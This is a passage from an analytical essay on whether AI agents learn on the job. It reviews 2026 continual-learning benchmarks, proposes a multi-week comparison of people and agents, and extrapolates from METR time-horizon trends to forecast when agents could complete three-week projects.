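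Agents often kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. But they could also overreact to feedback. In sales forecasting, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. A round later, it decided that it had underestimated demand and predicted growth of about 16% a year. Its overall score had barely changed between the two decisions, from 0.945 to 0.936.

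Agents sometimes did much worse with experience. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a unit of betting) when it started each poker hand afresh, but 115 when it kept a notepad. It may have wrongly applied notes about one opponent to the next.

The newest model in these results is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page lists the same 12 systems with slightly different figures. Snorkel AI is still measuring how well people do on some of the tasks. The best evidence on newer models comes from other benchmarks.

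### Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on office work. It has 120 ladders, each a series of five assignments for someone in a particular job. Later assignments use findings from earlier ones, and the agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist to reach the next assignment. In one ladder, the agent works for a chip team. It lists the bug fixes that affect the team's processor, diagnoses a faulty counter, patches the design, prepares the patch for security approval and writes a notice for customers.

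Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 performed best of the 17 combinations of harness and model. When it could revise each failed submission once after feedback, it passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed 23.3% of the ladders.

The share of ladders passed can only fall from one level to the next, because an agent that fails a level never reaches the one after it. It is more informative to calculate the pass rate among the ladders on which the agent reached the level:

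pass rate at level k = ladders passed at level k / ladders passed at level k − 1

| Level | Ladders Opus 5 passed, out of 120 | Pass rate among those it reached | Average checklist items | Pass rate in an example without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 86% | 19 | 65% |
| 2 | 68 | 66% | 22 | 75% |
| 3 | 47 | 69% | 26 | 82% |
| 4 | 40 | 85% | 31 | 86% |
| 5 | 28 | 70% | 37 | 88% |

Opus 5 did about as well at level 5 as at levels 2 and 3, although the checklists had become much longer. Across all 17 combinations, the median pass rate rose from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5. This rise could be due to learning or to selection. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical agent that never learns and has a 90% chance of passing any level on half the ladders and a 40% chance on the other half. Its pass rate still rises from 65% to 88% because it drops out of the hard ladders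 early. Safelite's figures had a similar problem when weak installers left.

Letting agents revise raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but this gain doesn't isolate learning either. An agent given a hint and a second attempt should do better even if it forgets everything afterwards.

*Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that to see what agents carry over from one ladder to another, researchers would need another comparison, in which they reset the agent's memory before each ladder. To measure learning within a ladder, they would also need to give a fresh agent the files from the earlier levels, since later assignments often depend on them. The benchmark already lets researchers start an agent at any level with prepared files. If an agent that had worked through the first three levels did no better on the fourth than a fresh agent with equivalent files,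 its experience would have added nothing beyond those files. The full run with Opus 5 cost $721, so this comparison seems affordable.

### Controlling the experience and the rules

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final test the same and varies what the agent experiences beforehand. In one part, the agent asks up to 20 questions to work out the explanation behind a puzzling story. It either starts without preparation or first works through six other stories and sees their solutions. This experience raised Qwen 3.6 Plus's score from 24.5 to 37.1 out of 100, while the changes for the other four models could have been due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest final score, 44.4, but gained only 2.8 points from the experience.

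In another part, the agent attempted a computation, then saw either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. It then had to do the same computation on a new input. Qwen 3.6 Plus succeeded 94% of the time after seeing the explanation and code, and 6% after seeing only the answer. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 78% and 34%. Agents that saw the code could adapt it, so this is mostly evidence that they can reuse a procedure someone gives them. A reviewer who corrects a file without explaining why gives an agent something closer to the answer alone.

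AhaBench also has agents run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. This test has no stateless comparison, but it tracks profit throughout the year. In a version without incidents such as machine faults, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended the year with an average profit of $495, but its running total averaged a loss of $10 over the year because it took so long to find products that fitted the machine. Kimi K2.6's earnings instead fell from $5.89 a day in the first three months to $2.86 a day in the last three.

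Cheng and colleagues describe AgentCL, another 2026 benchmark, as using task sequences that control which parts of a solution can be reused, so researchers know which earlier work should help. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the sequences cover coding, research and language reasoning.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 text games designed to rule out help from knowledge gained in training. Their rules are unfamiliar, and some contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted but working hard doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times. From the first few attempts to the last few, Kimi K3's scores rose by 16.9 points when it kept complete records, but by only 0.3 points when it had no memory of earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5's scores rose by 11.4 points with complete records and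 fell by 5.1 without memory, so the improvement came almost entirely from experience.

The newest models improved even more in OpenCode, a coding harness that lets them write files and run calculations. GPT-6 Astra's scores rose by 23.8 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 23.0. Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, by 25.2 points, although its average score was about ten points lower than Opus 5.5's.

Half of the games change the characters, objects or layout between attempts but keep the same rules. Li and colleagues compared them with versions in which nothing changed, to see whether agents had learned the rules or just memorised successful actions. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5's rate fell much less, from 4.1 to 3.5. Sonnet 5 seems to have relied more on remembering particular situations, which would be a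 serious weakness on a migration where every file is different.

Li and colleagues also found that the best people reached higher peak scores than any of the agents, but the comparison favors people. For each game, the researchers used the student with the highest peak score out of 21 to 30. These students averaged 84.3 points, compared with 80.1 for Opus 5.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code, but the agents' scores are averages over several runs. Comparing the agents with a typical student would be fairer.

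### Following people and agents over time

Gains on short tasks don't show whether an agent would keep up with a person over a longer project. METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early attempt to compare how people's and agents' scores rise with time on the same machine-learning research problems. The best agents scored higher than people when both had two hours, but people benefited more from extra time and narrowly overtook the agents at eight hours. People's lead was larger at 32 hours, but that total combined separate attempts, so it doesn't show what anyone would learn in 32 hours of continuous work.

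*EdgeBench* measured newer agents for 12 hours. In curves fitted to its results, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are about level after one hour, and Opus 4.8 is slightly ahead after 12. But GPT-5.5 has a higher fitted ceiling, 0.60 compared with 0.55, so it would overtake Opus 4.8 again after roughly 60 hours if the curves held. Small errors in the fit would move that point a lot, so a 12-hour test can't establish which agent would be better on a project lasting several days.

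A more recent comparison of people and agents uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little sign that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro improved over up to 30 playthroughs. The agents took notes but rarely tried different strategies. Even with an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives.

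Newer models have done much better, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Players get ten playthroughs, and only the better of the last two counts. An experienced person needs two to four hours per playthrough, or 20 to 40 hours for the full test. Epoch AI recruited 15 people, paid them for up to 60 hours each, and used the results of the 13 who didn't drop out early. Frontier models began to outscore the median person on average with the release of GPT-6 Astra, and they occasionally matched the best person.

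To find out how much of this was learning, Epoch AI also ran agents that got only two playthroughs and had to score as highly as possible from the start. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models achieved two or three more. Epoch AI counted the better of two playthroughs in both cases. Counting the best of ten would usually have given a higher score even for an agent that learned nothing.

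Epoch AI couldn't make people forget the game, so it compared their last two playthroughs with their first two. It notes that this may exaggerate how much people learned, since they knew the early playthroughs wouldn't count. A second group of people who played only twice, with both playthroughs counting, would make the comparison with agents fairer.

A score can also overstate how much a player has learned. Astra's scores jumped partly because it worked out how to use one card to avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI has since banned the card so that the benchmark measures more than whether a player finds that trick.

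### A test that spans weeks

None of these benchmarks follows people and agents through several weeks of connected work. *MetaClaw* (2026) comes closest in form. It simulates 30 workdays in which the rules change in response to users' feedback, but each day has only 10 to 15 questions, whereas a person on a three-week project works for about 120 hours.

A better test could use real three-week projects, such as migrations of private codebases that no model has seen. Agents and skilled people new to the codebase would each do a whole project. On days 1, 5, 10 and 15, researchers would pause the work and set a few short tasks in the same codebase, such as converting an unusual file. They would vary the order of these tasks between participants, because the later tasks might otherwise be easier.

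| Who does the short tasks | Project files | Experience of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that has done the work so far | Its own | Context, notes and any weight updates |
| Fresh copy of the agent | The same files | None |
| Fresh copy with the first agent's notes | The same files | Notes only |
| Person who has done the work so far | Their own | Everything they remember |
| Equally skilled person new to the project | The same files | None |

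The agent's gain on day d is its score minus the fresh copy's score on the same tasks. A person's gain is their score minus the newcomer's. The fresh workers get the project files in their current state, so finished work doesn't count as learning. The third row shows how much of what the agent learned is in its notes. According to the weak claim, people learn more than agents as a project goes on, so

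human gain on day d − agent gain on day d

should increase between the first week and the third.

The test should also make some experience obsolete, for example by replacing one coding convention at the start of the second week. A reviewer could also mention a preference only once. Short tasks in the third week would show whether each worker had adopted the new convention and remembered the preference. The reviewer shouldn't know whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Nobody should write rules or tests for the agent the way developers did in the Bun and compiler projects. The researchers should record how much of the reviewer's time each worker takes, because an agent that needs constant correction lacks what an employee would have learned.

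To test the strong claim that agents need on-the-job learning to complete multi-week tasks, researchers would have to grade finished projects as well as short tasks. An agent could complete a migration without learning much, which would be evidence against the claim, or learn a great deal and still fail.

Testing people would take a lot of working time. Suppose experienced workers pass 70% of the short tasks and fresh workers pass 50%. The researchers would need about 90 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With four short tasks on each of the chosen days, that means at least 23 people working 120 hours each, or 2,760 hours, slightly more than people spent on all of METR's original tasks. Detecting a difference of the same size between people's gain and agents' gain would take about twice as many attempts, because both gains are uncertain. Scoring quality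 or working time instead of a simple pass or fail would require fewer attempts. The researchers could also start with agents alone, since an agent working five times as fast as a person would finish each project in about a day.

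## When substitutes could support multi-week work

Nobody has run such a test, so any date for when agents could do multi-week work has to be extrapolated, and METR's measurements allow a simple extrapolation. A stronger model can make up for not knowing a project by working out more of it during the task, as a very good contractor would. If models keep getting stronger, missing context would only delay agents. They would first complete projects that take a newcomer three weeks, and some months later those that take a maintainer three weeks.

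### From a ratio to a delay

Suppose that a newcomer takes r times as long as a maintainer, and that agents' time horizon, measured in newcomers' time, doubles every D months. To complete a task that takes a maintainer t hours, an agent needs a horizon of r·t. It reaches that horizon

lag = D·log₂(r)

months after it reaches a horizon of t. With the ratios of 5 to 18 from METR's small experiment and the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, the lag is between 8.4 and 15 months. Every halving of the ratio shortens it by one doubling time.

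This calculation assumes that the ratio is the same for tasks of every length, that the trend continues at its current rate, and that agents get nothing from notes or context that would reduce their disadvantage. The ratio is the easiest of these to vary. Let it be r₀ for a task of length t₀ and change with length as

r(t) = r₀·(t/t₀)^γ

so that the lag becomes

lag = D·(log₂(r₀) + γ·log₂(t/t₀))

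If γ is positive, the lag increases with task length, and the horizon measured in maintainers' time doubles only every D(1 + γ) months, which is every 4.3 months if γ is 0.2.

The best models had a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, and a three-week project takes 120 hours of work. The table shows when an agent would have a 50% chance of completing one.

| Whose three weeks, and how the ratio behaves | Ratio at 120 hours | Lag | Date |
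|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer's | 1 | None | May 2027 |
| A maintainer's, ratio falls (70 minutes plus 2.1 times the maintainer's time) | 2.1 | 3.9 months | September 2027 |
| A maintainer's, ratio stays at 5 | 5 | 8.4 months | January 2028 |
| A maintainer's, ratio stays at 18 | 18 | 15 months | August 2028 |
| A maintainer's, ratio grows from 12 on a five-minute task (γ = 0.2) | 51 | 20 months | January 2029 |

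The later dates look doubtful. A constant ratio of 18 means a newcomer would need 2,160 hours, or more than a year, to do what a maintainer does in three weeks. Most people would learn the project long before then. The ratio could grow only if long projects depend on things newcomers can't easily discover, such as the reason the company rejected a particular design years ago.

The ratio is more likely to fall, as it does for the new hire in the earlier calculation. But the September 2027 date depends heavily on the trend continuing for tasks much longer than those METR first measured. Capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", in the words of the title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues.

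### How the dates could move

If the doubling time returned to the seven months seen from 2019 to 2025, the lag for ratios of 5 to 18 would be 16 to 29 months. One reason to expect a slowdown is that companies achieved some of the recent gains by rapidly increasing the computing power they use for RL. They can't keep multiplying it once RL makes up a large part of their total spending.

AI's contribution to AI research could instead shorten the lag. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. If the doubling time halved, the lag would be only four to seven and a half months.

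The dates are also for 50% success. Horizons at 80% success have been four to six times shorter, which adds another seven to nine months. If METR's human times were systematically off by a factor of 2.3, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, every date would move about four months earlier or later.

Agents could take longer to manage multi-week tasks outside software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In a field where the horizon is 100 times shorter than in software but grows equally fast, agents would be two years behind their software performance.

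Dividing projects into smaller tasks could bring the dates forward. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra suggests that many long software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If this were completely true, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others and keeping records. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. It might take two months to split a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding. Even then, an agent would need only a two-month horizon to split the project, and at the current rate agents would reach that almost six months before they reached a six-month horizon.

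The formula doesn't cover information that an agent can't uncover however capable it is, such as a preference that a reviewer has never stated. For this part of the job, the delay depends on how well the agent uses feedback.

### How fast each route works

Agents can improve through their context, saved notes, pooled retraining and new model releases, and these work at very different speeds. The table uses the earlier example of an agent that works five times as fast as a person and finishes a three-week project in 24 hours.

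| Route | How often it can change the agent | What it adds | Opportunities in a 24-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Every step | Whatever happened in this session | About 2,900 |
| Notes and summaries | At each handoff, or whenever the agent writes a note | Lessons someone put into words | About 23 handoffs |
| Pooled retraining | Every five hours at best | What many users' reactions have in common | At most about five |
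| New model release | Every two or three months | General ability | Roughly a 1% chance of one |

A model gets nearly all of its knowledge about a particular project through the fast routes, which are context and notes. Most gains in general ability come through the slow routes, so on a three-week project the model depends on its context, its notes and the abilities it had on the first day.

Over a year, model releases matter far more. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At the current trend, the time horizon should grow by about 60% in that time, although METR's estimates for these two models rose from about five hours to 12. The new hire in the earlier calculation goes from 30% to about 52% of full productivity in three weeks but can never improve more than 3.3-fold, while horizons are growing about tenfold a year. These numbers aren't directly comparable,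 because the first measures output per hour and the second measures task length. But a person's improvement comes early and levels off, while a company that keeps switching to the latest model gets improvements for as long as the trend lasts.

Some researchers expect the slow routes to speed up. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, discussed this with Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten on Patel's podcast in September 2026. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese article about the episode, 张 reports that all three expect new releases to go from every three months to every week, every day and eventually every hour, and that continual learning would be truly solved only then.

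According to O'Neill, fine-tuning and distillation cause catastrophic forgetting after a developer has made several hundred small updates for one company or task. RL changes the weights so little that the model keeps its general abilities but also gains little new knowledge. At one update every five hours, three calendar weeks allow only about 100 updates, so forgetting may be less of a problem for a short project than learning too little. Even hourly releases wouldn't help much unless the developer trained on records from that project.

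### Making up for slow learning with more experience

Speed and shared experience can compensate if agents need more examples than people. Suppose that an agent needs k times as many attempts to learn something, works v times as fast, and shares its lessons perfectly among m copies. Compared with a person, it takes

k / (v·m)

times as long. With a speed of five and 16 copies, as many as worked on the C compiler, the agents could need 80 times as many attempts and still learn in the same calendar time.

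That works only if the copies have different experiences. When all 16 compiler agents got stuck on the same bug, they learned little more than one would have. It also works only if the agents don't have to wait for people. If a reviewer makes two comments a day, an engineer who needs ten to learn what the reviewer wants will take five working days. An agent that needs three times as many will take 15, the whole length of the project, however fast it writes code.

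An agent could instead use its speed to repeat the work. In the three calendar weeks that a person needs, an agent that finishes in 24 hours could do the migration 21 times. The developer of the TypeScript migration did something similar with three runs, improving the rules after each. Even without learning, an agent with a one-in-eight chance of success per attempt would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 21 attempts, if the attempts were independent. But agents tend to fail some tasks every time, and somebody has to recognise the successful attempt, although tests can often do this for a migration.

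### Forecasts of when agents will learn on the job

In his June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work. Early in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel now thinks automated research will then produce AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Such AI would have to be able to learn on the job.

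Progress in mathematics convinced Patel. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models do best, because researchers can measure whether an idea makes training more efficient, and because much of the work consists of persistently combining known ideas.

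In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel stands by his original diagnosis. He says that models are still less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. He expects AI researchers, human or automated, to remove that limitation. However, an advertisement on his podcast says that his team's agent uses a file of his preferences to suggest edits and choose clips for him to review, which is the kind of substitute he doubted in 2025. The advertisement is weak evidence of how well the agent works because a sponsor paid for it.

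One objection to Patel's new forecast is that researchers first have to turn a vague ability into something they can measure. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. If tests graded the work, researchers could measure how much an agent improves during a migration in about a day. They would need much longer to measure improvement by a reviewer's satisfaction. Automated research might therefore produce agents that can learn a codebase well before it produces ones that can learn an editor's job.

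Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that automated research will speed up so much. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he puts the chance of AI that is more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. He doubts that better AI could keep getting much more progress out of a fixed amount of computing power and real data, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such AI before 2029 above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects limitations such as models' need for so much data to "melt away" soon afterwards.

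The guests on the September podcast also disagreed about what could go wrong. According to 张, Schulman thinks AI could surpass top experts in all work done on a computer in three to four years. But in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he describes a cycle in which each new model amazes people and starts to feel dumb after a month or so. This could be because users improve at the work during that month and the model doesn't, though they may just be discovering weaknesses that were always there. If there is no superintelligence in 2036, Millidge's explanation is that models mastered every benchmark but never generalised to real work, and that nobody solved continual learning, though he considers this unlikely.

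In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He doesn't think this will make them dramatically different in nature. His view is consistent with agents using notes and long contexts to complete very long software projects, while still not learning as people do.

Useful agents may also spread slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capabilities will. For example, an agent can't use a company's decisions as context if nobody recorded them or gave it access, and changing that could take longer than 15 months.

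Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If the gap keeps growing, the 3.6-month trend will give dates that are too early for any project whose quality is hard to check.

### What happened to earlier forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. The 2019–2025 trend implied a bit less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress had sped up. By March, she thought her forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and she now guessed more than 100 hours.

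| Forecast | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trend of 2019–2025: under 20 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
| Cotra, January 2026: median of 24 hours | At the top of her 15–40 range |
| Cotra, March 2026: more than 100 hours | Less than half of that |
| Sholto Douglas: satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026 | Better memory, but ordinary use still leaves the weights fixed |

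Her January forecast was too low and her March one looks too high, although the year isn't over and an error of 2.3 in METR's human times would nearly close the gap. METR also changed its tasks during the year, so the November figure isn't a perfect test of either forecast. At the current rate, a 100-hour horizon would arrive around April 2027.

Forecasts about learning itself have been harder to judge. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Sutskever agreed with Patel that it was a major obstacle. Agents' memory has improved, but ordinary use still doesn't change their weights. Douglas's prediction has probably not come true, unless notes and long contexts count as a "satisfying"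 solution.

Google's research shows that weight updates were still far from ready at the start of the year. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when something surprising happens. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, has some layers that update quickly and others that change slowly to protect old knowledge. Its test model had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't show whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, its lead researcher, doubted that it would be enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that an AI with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was solving. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more hopeful, and thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers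 away.

Progress on long tasks in 2026 was faster than the old trend predicted, while learning in the weights advanced more slowly than optimists hoped. This is some evidence that agents can get much better at long software tasks before anyone solves continual learning.

Erdil's prediction that AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, by 2027 will be easier to check. Many of these games take people dozens of hours, so to beat new ones without a guide, an agent would have to keep learning for the equivalent of a working week or more.
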